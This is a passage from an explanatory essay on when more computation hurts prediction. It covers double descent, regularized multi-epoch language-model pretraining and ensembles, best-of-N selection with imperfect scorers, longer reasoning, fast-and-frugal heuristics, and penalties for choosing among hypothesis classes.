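The peaks depend heavily on the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues saw them most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* adds that they appear when the trainer uses neither early stopping nor regularization, which steers training towards simpler solutions, for example by penalizing large weights. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that in certain linear regressions, a well-chosen penalty on large weights makes the error fall steadily as the model grows, and finds that such a penalty can also reduce the peak in neural networks. According to *Not All Explanations for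 Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because standard training already includes some of these safeguards. The higher error at the peak therefore seems to come from forcing a model to fit every label, including the wrong ones, when it is barely able to do so.

### Preferences among hypotheses

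The size of the hypothesis class can't explain the second descent. A larger network may have lower error than a smaller one of the same design, but it can usually compute everything the smaller one can, so its VC dimension is at least as high and its worst-case bound is no better.

Belkin and colleagues argue that a larger class contains more hypotheses that fit the data, and the simplest of them may be simpler than any in the smaller class. When they fitted a curve through 10 points, their measure of the size of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve was visibly smoother. A larger class helps only if the learner prefers small weights and smooth functions suit the task.

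Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, generalizes this by recommending that the learner use a very flexible hypothesis class with a "soft inductive bias", which favors some hypotheses over others but rules none out. His main example is a polynomial with terms up to the 15th power and a penalty that increases with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner fits a straight line, because the higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. Wilson compared it with an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial and a 2nd-order one on three problems, using training sets of different sizes. The penalized polynomial did as well as or better than both at every size. It matched the 2nd-order polynomial on small training sets and could use its extra flexibility on large ones.

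There is a bound that allows for such preferences. Give each hypothesis h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis has a true error of at most

(error on the sample) + sqrt((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where n is the number of examples. If all |H| hypotheses in a finite class have equal weight, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H|, and the learner pays for the size of the class as before. But if shorter descriptions get more weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor, the learner pays only for the length of the hypothesis it picks. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most 8 percentage points above its error on the sample. For 10,000 bits the figure is 26 points. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the amount of computation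 that went into training.

Wilson reports that such bounds can be informative for real networks. One bound guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on a standard image task for a network with millions of parameters. He also cites evidence that larger networks often compress to fewer bits after training than smaller ones, possibly because simple solutions occupy a larger share of the possible weight settings in larger networks and are therefore easier to find during training.

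However, the bound applies to a network only after someone has trained and compressed it. It doesn't explain why training finds a compressible solution, which Wilson calls an open question. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) likewise says that working out which measure of complexity training keeps low is a challenging puzzle. Still, Wilson's account weakens the inference that a larger class of hypotheses requires more data. The anonymous commenter's argument holds only if the learner has no useful preferences among the hypotheses that fit the data.

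### More passes and more parameters on the same text

Language models are now the main test case because the computation used to train them has grown much faster than the supply of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a setup with a fixed number of distinct tokens and unlimited computation, which the trainer may use for more passes over the data, a larger network or other changes to the training.

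*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains shrank quickly. The 2023 formula predicts that further passes never raise the loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that further passes do raise it. They point out that the earlier researchers left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

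Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on text the networks hadn't seen. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Under standard settings, a network with 300 million parameters improved for several passes over the data and then got worse. Larger networks gained little. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a network with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. So far, the results look as the commenter would expect, since the larger network used more computation and did worse on the same data.

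Kim and colleagues then changed the weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The usual setting is 0.1. The best settings turned out to be 0.8 for the smallest network, 1.6 for the 300-million one and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, a larger network always did better. The loss closely followed the formula

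0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The largest network had seven parameters for every token of text, while a common rule for spending computation efficiently recommends 20 tokens for every parameter.

The other change was to train several networks separately and average their predictions, a method called an ensemble. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than 3.43, the formula's limit for a single network of unlimited size. Large ensembles worked best with about twice as many passes and half as much weight decay as a single network, so the networks that worked best together were individually more overfitted.

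To express these gains in data, Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss:

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best network | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited network size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay, ensembles of unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

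The 5.17 means that the standard method would need about a billion tokens to do as well. The last two rows are extrapolations, and the last one involves two, first to infinitely many networks and then to infinitely large ones. Kim and colleagues actually observed savings of 2.09 times for a single network with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five such networks. They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is still a small amount of text for a language model, and found similar savings.

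Some of the saving comes from weight decay, which takes almost no extra computation. With the right amount of it, a 300-million-parameter network reached a loss of 3.57, well below the 3.75 of the best network under standard settings. The further gains from larger networks and ensembles take more computation.

Extra computation can improve a network without making it larger or adding human text. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, mixed it with the original text, and trained a new 300-million-parameter network on the mixture. It reached a loss of 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best network trained in the ordinary way. When a single 300-million-parameter network generated the text instead, the new network did much better than its teacher, even though both had the same design and the same original data.

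Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing language model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one network trained on 73 billion. This comparison probably overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the network with more data was trained with another group's settings. On the 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%.

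### Batch size and the order of the text

The batch size is the number of text sequences a network processes before each weight update. Kim and colleagues chose a small batch size from tests that made a single pass over the data, then kept it fixed. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, rechecked their setting with a billion tokens and adjusted the batch size together with the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay.

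The best batch size was much smaller than usual. For a network with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of passes through the data from 8 to 20. Min thinks smaller batches help because their updates are noisier, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its data. A batch of 16 did worse than 64 because the many additional updates kept reducing the training loss without improving performance on new text.

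At the best batch size, the exact amount of weight decay mattered less. The value that was best after one pass stayed best until the gains stopped. Min's results therefore support the claim that better settings delay overfitting, but they suggest that strong weight decay is only one of several remedies.

Another remedy was to vary how the text appears. Kim and colleagues repeated the same sequences in the same order on every pass. Min compared this with shuffling the sequences and with cutting up the documents afresh each time:

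| Presentation of the text | Loss, batch of 64 | Loss, batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences and order | 3.011 | 3.205 |
| Sequences in a new order | 2.977 | 3.124 |
| Documents cut up afresh | 2.971 | 3.064 |

With this last method and a change to how the network represents tokens, the best number of passes rose to 32 for the 1.5-billion-parameter network and to 240 for a 153-million-parameter network. The smaller network had stopped improving after 40 passes under the earlier settings, which used large batches.

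Counting elementary steps doesn't capture how long training with small batches takes. The updates have to happen one after another, so extra processors can't speed them up much. Min estimates that a network with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text might need more than 20 years to reach its best point. An agent with many processors and little time would have to use larger batches and accept more overfitting.

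### Why averaging networks helps

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) also trained language models repeatedly on the same text, using 10 to 100 million tokens. The loss on new text reached its lowest point after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger networks reached that point in fewer passes. With the same amount of training computation, an ensemble of four networks had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single network of twice the width.

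Their theory divides a network's error into two parts. One part is common to all networks trained on the same data, and the other varies between networks because of random choices made before training. Averaging E networks divides the varying part by E and leaves the common part unchanged. In the mathematical model that Yang and colleagues analyse, only the varying part keeps growing late in training.

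With invented numbers, longer training might change the two parts as follows:

| | Common part | Differing part | Error of one network | Error of 16 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter training | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.025 |
| Longer training | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

Longer training makes a single network worse but the ensemble of 16 slightly better. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that members of a large ensemble should train for more passes than a network used alone.

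Yang and colleagues also calculate how to divide extra computation between more networks and longer training. In some tasks, the common part of the error keeps falling slowly, so both should grow. In others, it reaches its minimum after a certain amount of training, and further computation should then go into more networks. In both cases, if the dataset and the size of each network stay fixed, the error approaches a limit that adding networks cannot lower. The theory covers a simplified model with as many parameters as examples and, for these results, noiseless labels, so it explains the pattern in language models only by analogy.

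Training many separate networks takes a lot of computation. *q0* (2026) proposes building an ensemble with less computation by keeping snapshots of one network from successive stages of a long training run.

### Does the best loss rise with the budget?

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, examined recipes for choosing the network size and number of passes over the data for a given computing budget. For 100 million tokens of text, one recent recipe predicts that the loss is lowest at a budget of around 10^18 or 10^19 operations and gets worse with larger budgets. The prediction held up when Baron and colleagues trained networks according to the recipe, with the lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations.

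The rise is only an apparent counterexample to free disposal, because it comes from using the whole budget. Baron and colleagues define the budget as an upper limit, but they compare only configurations that use approximately all of it.

They made two corrections. First, they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the amount of text, the size of the network and the number of passes. In their fitted formula, doubling the passes raises the best weight decay by about 58%. Second, they allowed ensembles of networks. With both corrections, the loss fell steadily as the computing budget grew. It was 3.27 at 10^19 operations and below 3.20 at 10^20. By their rule of thumb for 100 million tokens, a second network is worth training from about 2 × 10^19 operations and a third from about 8 × 10^19. Beyond that, nearly all the extra computation should go into more networks.

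With the first correction but no ensembles, the loss still began to rise, though at a higher budget. Baron and colleagues suggest that their formulas may have become unreliable, because the recipe called for far larger networks or far more passes over the data than any they had fitted. A single network with perfect settings might therefore have kept improving.

In all of these training experiments, more computation did harm because the training procedure used it in a fixed way. With better regularization or the averaging of several networks, training could benefit from far more computation on the same text. Even without those changes, a trainer can measure the loss on held-out text after each pass and keep the version of the network with the lowest loss. The commenter's prediction describes the uncorrected procedures fairly well, but not what a trainer with more computation could achieve.

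### Choosing the best of many answers

A simple way to use more computation after training is best-of-N, where the network produces N answers and a scorer selects the one it rates highest. The scorer is usually another network, trained on limited data such as people's judgements of earlier answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the scorer makes mistakes.

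Suppose 30% of a network's answers to a mathematics question are right, and the scorer gives each of these 0.8 points. Another 69% are wrong and get 0.3. The remaining 1% are wrong but persuasive, and get 0.95. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the sample contains at least one right answer and no persuasive wrong one. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.69^N, which gives:

| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is right | Average score of the chosen answer |
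|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.90 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.94 |

Up to 10 answers, the extra sampling mostly finds right answers. After that, it mostly finds wrong answers that the scorer rates too highly. The score keeps rising, so someone watching only the score would think the method was still improving. The same thing happens when a planner searches harder for a good plan in a model it has estimated from data.

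Huang and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. They also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical size. If the network's answers meet strict conditions, however, best-of-N with the right N can do as well as any method.

In the example, a better scorer would make a larger sample safe. If more training data cut the share of persuasive wrong answers from 1% to 0.01%, choosing among 300 answers would succeed 97% of the time. So an agent that always samples as many answers as its computing budget allows needs more data as that budget grows. An agent can avoid this need by stopping at 10 answers, but it has to know that 10 is the right number.

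### A selection rule that allows for mistakes

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It limits how much more often an answer can be chosen than the network would produce it unaided, rather than simply taking the highest score. It does this because a scorer trained on typical answers is least reliable on rare ones. In the example, choosing among 100 answers makes the persuasive wrong ones 63 times as common as before, while the right ones become barely more common.

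The limit is a penalty based on coverage. A selection rule's coverage is the probability that the rule returns an answer divided by the probability that the network produces it, averaged over the answers the rule returns. In the example, a rule that maximizes the expected score minus 0.05 times the coverage returns a right answer 95% of the time and a persuasive wrong one 5% of the time. This is better than best-of-N at any N. Sampling more answers doesn't lower the 95%, since it only lets the agent carry out the rule more exactly.

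Huang and colleagues prove that their method achieves the best possible guarantee in their framework, and that past a certain point, sampling more answers doesn't lower its quality. In their experiments, its accuracy held steady where best-of-N's declined. But someone still has to choose the size of the penalty. In the example, a penalty 20 times smaller would reduce the share of right answers to 68%, and with no penalty the rule would always return a persuasive wrong answer.

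No amount of sampling can fully make up for a poor scorer. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method falls short of a comparison rule by at least

¼ × sqrt(C × ε²)

where C is the coverage of the comparison rule (at least 16) and ε² is the scorer's average squared error. Suppose the right answers make up 1% of what the network produces, so a rule that returned only those would have a coverage of 100. If the scorer's typical error is 0.1, the shortfall can be 0.25 however much computation the agent uses. Reducing it takes a better scorer or a network that produces right answers more often, and both usually require more data.

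As in training, the procedure causes the fall in accuracy. Best-of-N treats the scorer's judgement as correct and applies it to increasingly rare answers. The alternative uses the same scorer and the same amount of computation, but its accuracy doesn't fall.

### Longer reasoning

A network can also use more computation on one answer by writing a longer chain of thought. This often helps, but only up to a point. *s1* (2025) measured how accuracy on competition mathematics problems changed with the number of tokens in a model's reasoning. One model reached 57% with about 7,300 tokens. The methods in the study eventually stopped improving accuracy, or failed because the reasoning became hard to control or too long for the model to process.

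On some tasks, longer reasoning lowers accuracy. This is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance falls as a resource grows. Researchers first studied inverse scaling in larger networks, some of which repeated more falsehoods or showed more social bias than smaller ones. They found that larger networks can use their extra capacity to imitate undesirable patterns or follow misleading signals. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks built to show the same trend with longer reasoning, and suggests that current training may inadvertently encourage models to apply more computation in the wrong way.

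A simple calculation shows how the same habit can help on one task and do harm on another. Suppose a model keeps revising its answer, and each revision turns 10% of its wrong answers into right ones and 2% of its right answers into wrong ones. Its accuracy then moves towards 10/12, or about 83%, wherever it starts:

| Revisions | Accuracy on an easy task | Accuracy on a hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% |
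| 5 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 84% | 81% |

The gains from revising flatten out on the hard task, while on the easy task every revision makes the model less accurate on average. The model's parameters and data stay the same throughout, so this drop in accuracy comes from continuing to revise and always reporting the latest answer. The model could avoid the drop by keeping its first answer, but only if it could tell which kind of task it was facing.

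## Why do simple rules sometimes beat methods that compute more?

Psychologists have found that simple rules for making choices often predict new cases better than statistical methods that weigh all the available information. The simple rules seem to do better because they contain assumptions that suit the task. A method that computes more can include the same assumptions, so these results are weaker evidence for the anonymous commenter's view than they appear.

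### Bounded rationality and the cost of effort

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. A house hunter, for example, might decide what would be acceptable and take the first house that meets that standard. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) explain in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* that Simon's idea of bounded rationality covers both the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment. They complain that most researchers have neglected the environment, whose structure can explain why a crude rule works well in the right setting.

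Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that, beyond a certain point, more information or computation typically makes predictions worse, even when it takes no extra time or effort. They call this a less-is-more effect. It conflicts with the usual view that heuristics, or simple rules that ignore some of the information, save effort but lose some accuracy. On that view, someone who had unlimited time and could get information without effort would have no use for heuristics.

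### Take-the-best and tallying

Two of the best-known heuristics use several cues to predict which of two options ranks higher on some measure. For example, they might use colour and softness to predict which of two papayas is tastier. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it predicts correctly, counting only the pairs where it favours one option.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced take-the-best, which works as follows:

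1. Rank the cues by validity, highest first.
2. Go through them in that order until one cue favours one of the options.
3. Choose that option and ignore the remaining cues. If no cue favours either option, guess.

Tallying counts how many cues favour each option and chooses the option with more. It uses validity only to decide which way each cue points.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, give a small table of five comparisons. With their cues relabelled for papayas, it looks like this:

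| Pair | Better colour | Softer | Larger | Tastier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | neither | right |
| 2 | left | right | left | right |
| 3 | neither | right | neither | left |
| 4 | left | left | left | left |
| 5 | left | left | right | left |
| Validity | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1/3 | |

The larger papaya was tastier in only one of three pairs, so both rules reverse this cue and favour the smaller papaya.

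Now suppose that in a new pair, the left papaya is softer and larger, and the right one has a better colour. Take-the-best checks softness first, chooses the left papaya and stops. Tallying chooses the right papaya, because colour and smaller size favour it and only softness favours the left one.

Linear regression chooses a weight for each cue to minimize the squared error on the five known pairs. Here the weights are 0.40 for colour, 0.37 for softness and −0.34 for size. For the new pair they add up to −0.40 + 0.37 − 0.34 = −0.37, which is negative, so regression chooses the right papaya. It gives colour more weight than softness, even though softness has the higher validity, because it allows for the overlap between cues, which take-the-best and tallying ignore.

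### Accuracy on new cases

In the 1970s Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights often predict about as well as regression. Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that when Dawes presented this at conferences, distinguished members of the audience told him it was impossible. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein later tested the methods on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Todd and Gigerenzer report these averages:

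| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Linear regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best and predicted new data worst, so it overfitted. However, the differences are small, and ordinary regression is a weak baseline because it has no protection against overfitting.

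Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a neural network, on the task of judging which of two cities has more people. Take-the-best matched or beat every other method when they learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse with larger samples. Brighton then pointed out that the test had included the cities used for training, which rewards overfitting. When he redid the analysis and tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

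A broader comparison is less favourable to simple rules. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) used 63 data sets on subjects from biology to sports. When the methods were trained on half of the objects in each data set, their average accuracy on the other half was 74.7% for logistic regression, 74.6% for a decision-tree method, 74.3% for take-the-best and 72.5% for tallying. But when they had only a few comparisons to learn from, tallying was generally the most accurate.

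Şimşek and Buckmann explain that a learner can find out from very little data which way a cue points. Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time. After one comparison, the learner has the right direction with probability 0.8, so it can expect to judge 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of new pairs correctly. It can expect 74% after three comparisons and 77% after five, close to the maximum of 80%.

### Bias and variance

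Gigerenzer and Brighton explain less-is-more effects with a formula that Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat discussed in 1992:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If many learners use the same method on different samples of the same size, bias is the gap between their average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how widely their predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

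Gigerenzer and Brighton give an example with an invented yearly temperature pattern that follows a cubic curve. They fit polynomials to samples of 30 noisy measurements. A quadratic can't match the true pattern, so it is biased, while a 10th-degree polynomial can match it exactly. But the quadratic predicts better on average, because the fitted 10th-degree polynomial changes so much from one sample to the next.

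A rule that estimates nothing has no variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a study of seven investment problems in which 14 models used ten years of stock data to calculate how to divide money between funds. None consistently earned better returns than dividing the money equally.

The advantage of a rigid rule should shrink with more data, because variance falls, like estimation error, while bias from a fixed assumption doesn't. Suppose the average papaya weight in a crate is usually about 500 grams, with a standard deviation of 50 grams between crates and 100 grams between papayas in the same crate. Always guessing 500 grams for a crate's average gives a typical error of 50 grams. Weighing a few papayas and averaging them gives a typical error of 100 grams with one papaya, 50 with four and 25 with 16. The fixed guess is therefore better with fewer than four papayas and worse with more.

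Parpart and colleagues found such a reversal in one of the 20 data sets, where the task is to predict which of two houses sold for more. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 comparisons but worse after 100.

### More computation on the same set of rules

Gigerenzer and Brighton also compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that computes more. After choosing the first cue, the greedy version recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs that the first cue left undecided. It repeats this after choosing each later cue.

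Both versions choose from the same set of rules, which for ten cues contains about 3.7 billion, one for each way to order the cues and decide which way each one points. The anonymous commenter's argument about a growing hypothesis class therefore doesn't apply, yet the extra computation often makes predictions worse. In 35 of Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 data sets, the simpler ordering predicted better at some training sizes and worse at none. The greedy ordering had this advantage in four. The orderings did equally well in 22, and in the other two the simpler one was better with few comparisons and the greedy one with many.

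The greedy version probably does worse because each later estimate uses fewer pairs, which gives chance more influence. Gigerenzer and Brighton also constructed two artificial environments in which take-the-best has no bias. The greedy version did worse than take-the-best in one but better in the other, almost entirely because of differences in variance. A rule that takes less computation can therefore have the higher variance.

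### Heuristics as strong priors

Parpart and colleagues reject the conclusion that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. They show that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a prior (its beliefs before seeing the data) and updates it. A stronger prior takes more data to change.

Their first model is a regression with a prior that favours small weights, and it assumes that the learner knows in advance which way each cue points. If the prior is very weak, the data determine the weights, as in ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and become equal to one another. Their overall size doesn't affect the choice between two options, since weights of 0.001 on every cue lead to the same choices as weights of 1. In the limit, the model therefore makes the same choices as tallying, whatever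 the training data.

Parpart and colleagues tested a range of prior strengths on the 20 data sets. They used 10, 20 or 115 training comparisons, with 1,000 random splits of the data at each size, though two data sets were too small for the largest size. A prior of intermediate strength did best in every data set at every size. Even the version with almost no prior did better than tallying, so the less-is-more effect disappeared when the learner knew the cue directions. This suggests that regression often lost in earlier tests because it got some of the directions wrong.

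The second model learns the directions from data, and its prior limits how much it uses the overlap between cues. A weak prior makes it ordinary regression. If the prior is infinitely strong, the model weights each cue separately at 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. In the papaya table, those weights are 0.5 for colour, 0.6 for softness and −0.33 for size. The model then becomes take-the-best if it follows the cue with the strongest signal, or tallying if it counts how many cues favour each side.

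This time the less-is-more effects returned. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, take-the-best beat regression in 18 of the 20 data sets and tallying beat it in 11. But intermediate priors again did better than either extreme, in all 20 data sets with tallying and usually with take-the-best.

The papaya weights show why an intermediate prior can be better than both. A Bayesian learner who knows how much crates vary would treat the usual 500 grams as if it were the average of four papayas already weighed. The typical errors, in grams, are:

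| Papayas weighed | Always guess 500 g | Use the sample average | Combine the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 45 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| 16 | 50 | 25 | 22 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 9.8 |

The combined estimate has the lowest error at every sample size, but only because the prior is right. If the crate comes from a farm whose papayas average 700 grams, the combined estimate after one papaya has a typical error of 161 grams, compared with 100 grams for the sample average.

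Choosing a prior is harder for a real learner than it was in the experiments. Parpart and colleagues tried about 20 prior strengths and could see which was best on the test data, but a learner has to choose one beforehand. However, the best strength for a given data set was roughly the same at all training sizes, so a learner might be able to set it from earlier experience with similar tasks.

### Less computation or a better assumption?

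Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, distinguish how much computation a model takes from its ability to fit many different patterns. They say the two are independent in principle but usually go together in practice. They don't go together in Parpart and colleagues' models, where a Bayesian regression with an extremely strong prior takes far more computation than tallying but makes the same choices, and so is exactly as accurate. Tallying therefore doesn't owe its accuracy to how little computation it takes.

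In some environments, a reasoner who uses every cue would choose the same option as take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a proof of this by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon for cues whose errors are independent. Suppose three cues have validities of 95%, 80% and 60%, which correspond to odds of 19, 4 and 1.5. If the second and third cues both oppose the first, their combined odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is less than 19, so checking them can't change the decision. With validities of 75%, 70% and 65%, the odds are 3, 2.3 and 1.9. The two weaker cues together can then outweigh the first, and take-the-best makes avoidable mistakes.

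The preprint *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) makes a similar claim using active inference, a theory that treats perception and choice as approximate Bayesian inference. It reports that its model made the same choice as take-the-best in all 26,696 simulated choices that met its condition on the cues, and it predicts disagreements when the condition fails. If all the cues have the same validity, the model matches tallying.

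A simple rule can also contain knowledge that the competing method lacks. Brighton and Gigerenzer describe a study that compared ways to predict which customers would buy again. A simple rule classed customers as inactive if they hadn't bought anything for a set period, such as nine months. It was right for 83% of clothing customers, 77% of airline customers and 77% of music customers. A complex statistical model fitted to 40 weeks of purchases scored 75%, 74% and 77%. But experienced managers had recommended the periods, so the rule reflected years of experience that the statistical model lacked.

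This supports Soares's side of the dispute when the target is fixed. An agent with more computation may be able to do better than take-the-best by combining the same assumption with the rest of the data. The less-is-more results still matter for actual agents, because many methods that compute more don't include a suitable assumption. An agent that switches from tallying to ordinary regression just because it has enough computation may well need more data to be as accurate as before.

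Later work has tried to keep the useful assumption but apply it less rigidly. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) penalizes weights for departing from those of tallying or take-the-best, whereas ridge regression penalizes them for departing from zero. With a strong penalty the learner stays close to the heuristic, and with no penalty it uses ordinary regression. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) turns take-the-best into a probabilistic model, so a learner can infer the rule from data and add prior information.

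### Resource-rational analysis

More computation also takes more time, even when it improves accuracy. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which looks for the mental strategy with the highest expected utility after a deduction for the time and computation it uses. This is similar to the idea of a bounded-optimal program, applied to human thinking. For example, people often estimate an unknown number by starting from one they have in mind and adjusting it, and they tend to stop too close to the starting number. On Lieder and Griffiths's account, stopping early can be the best strategy if each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate only slightly.

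This gives a second reason to use a simple rule. Suppose take-the-best gets 71% of choices right and regression 68%, as in the 20 data sets, and a Bayesian method with a good prior would get 73%. If take-the-best takes no effort and the Bayesian method takes as much effort as five percentage points of accuracy are worth, take-the-best is the better choice. If faster computation reduces that effort to the equivalent of one point, the Bayesian method is better. The choice between these two therefore depends on the accuracy-effort trade-off. Regression is worse than take-the-best even if it takes no effort, because of the less-is-more effect.

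It is harder to establish which strategies people use. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) still treats take-the-best and tallying as standard theories of human choice. But Parpart and colleagues point out that a person who uses all the information but gives some of it little weight may make nearly the same choices as someone who ignores that part. If so, people who seem to follow simple rules in experiments may be using a more complex strategy.

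## What does it cost to find out how much computation to leave unused?

In most of the cases where extra computation did harm, the agent could have avoided it by using a smaller hypothesis class, a shorter horizon or fewer samples. But it has to learn from data which setting to use, and that can take additional data. It needs little more when each example shows how every candidate rule would have done, but it can need much more when it sees only the results of its own actions. An agent that can rewrite its own learning method has a further problem, because it might rewrite whatever keeps its hypothesis class small.

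### Penalties for larger classes

In the earlier example with two classes, the 10-bit class had the better guarantee with 2,000 examples and the 100-bit class had the better one with 20,000. The choice seemed to depend on the best error in each class, which the learner doesn't know. Structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, makes the choice without that knowledge:

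1. Before seeing any data, the learner lists the classes and gives each a weight. The weights add up to at most 1.
2. It divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, among the classes in proportion to their weights.
3. For each class, it calculates a margin. Except with the class's share of δ, no hypothesis in the class has a true error further than this from its error on the sample.
4. It picks the hypothesis for which the sample error plus the margin is lowest.

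For a finite class H with weight w and a sample of n examples, the margin is

sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)) / (2n))

This is the earlier margin for a single class with ln(1/w) added. If the two classes have equal weight, the extra term is only 0.69, and the guarantees hardly change:

| Examples | Guaranteed error if told which class to use | Guaranteed error if the learner has to choose |
|---|---|---|
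| 2,000 | 0.303 | 0.306 |
| 20,000 | 0.135 | 0.136 |

The list of classes can be infinite. Bandyopadhyay (2020), in *Measure Theoretic Approach to Nonuniform Learnability*, gives the k-th class a weight of 6/(π²k²), so the extra term grows only with the logarithm of the class's position. For the millionth class, the term is about 28, as much as 41 more bits of description would add.

A length penalty takes this further by treating each hypothesis as a class of its own, with a weight of 2^(−|h|) for a description of |h| bits. Whatever the size of the whole class, the margin is then the one given earlier for compressed networks:

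sqrt((|h|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Suppose a learner finds three rules, with descriptions of 20, 200 and 2,000 bits, that err on 20%, 10% and 2% of the sample. If these sample errors stay the same as the data grow, the guaranteed true errors with 95% confidence are:

| Examples | 20-bit rule | 200-bit rule | 2,000-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 37% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 18% | 28% |
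| 100,000 | 21% | 13% | 10% |

A learner that picks the rule with the lowest figure in each row moves to longer rules as it gets more data. An agent with a huge computation budget and 1,000 examples would use the 20-bit rule, even if it had found the other two.

The learner has to fix the description language before it sees the data. Bandyopadhyay points out that changing the code can make complex things simple and simple things complex, so the penalty helps only if good rules are short in the chosen language.

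### Validation on held-out data

A more direct method is to train one rule from each class and test them all on examples held out of training. By Hoeffding's inequality, 800·ln(40k) such examples are enough to pick, with 95% confidence, a rule whose accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the best of k rules.

Suppose an agent's computation budget has grown a billionfold, or by about 30 doublings, and the agent keeps one candidate class for the starting budget and one for each doubling. It then has 31 rules to compare, one from each class, which takes 5,699 held-out examples. Comparing just two rules would take 3,506. If the budget grew by another factor of a billion, the agent would need only 541 more examples.

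These numbers are still large for an agent with little data. In the first papaya example, the rule from the small class erred on 15% of papayas and the rule from the larger class on 19%. With 100 extra papayas for validation, chance typically shifts the measured difference between the two error rates by about 5 points. If the rules' mistakes are unrelated, the agent would pick the worse rule about 23% of the time. Doing so adds only 4 points of error, so the average increase is about one point. Large differences are easy to detect, so the ones that validation misses tend to be small.

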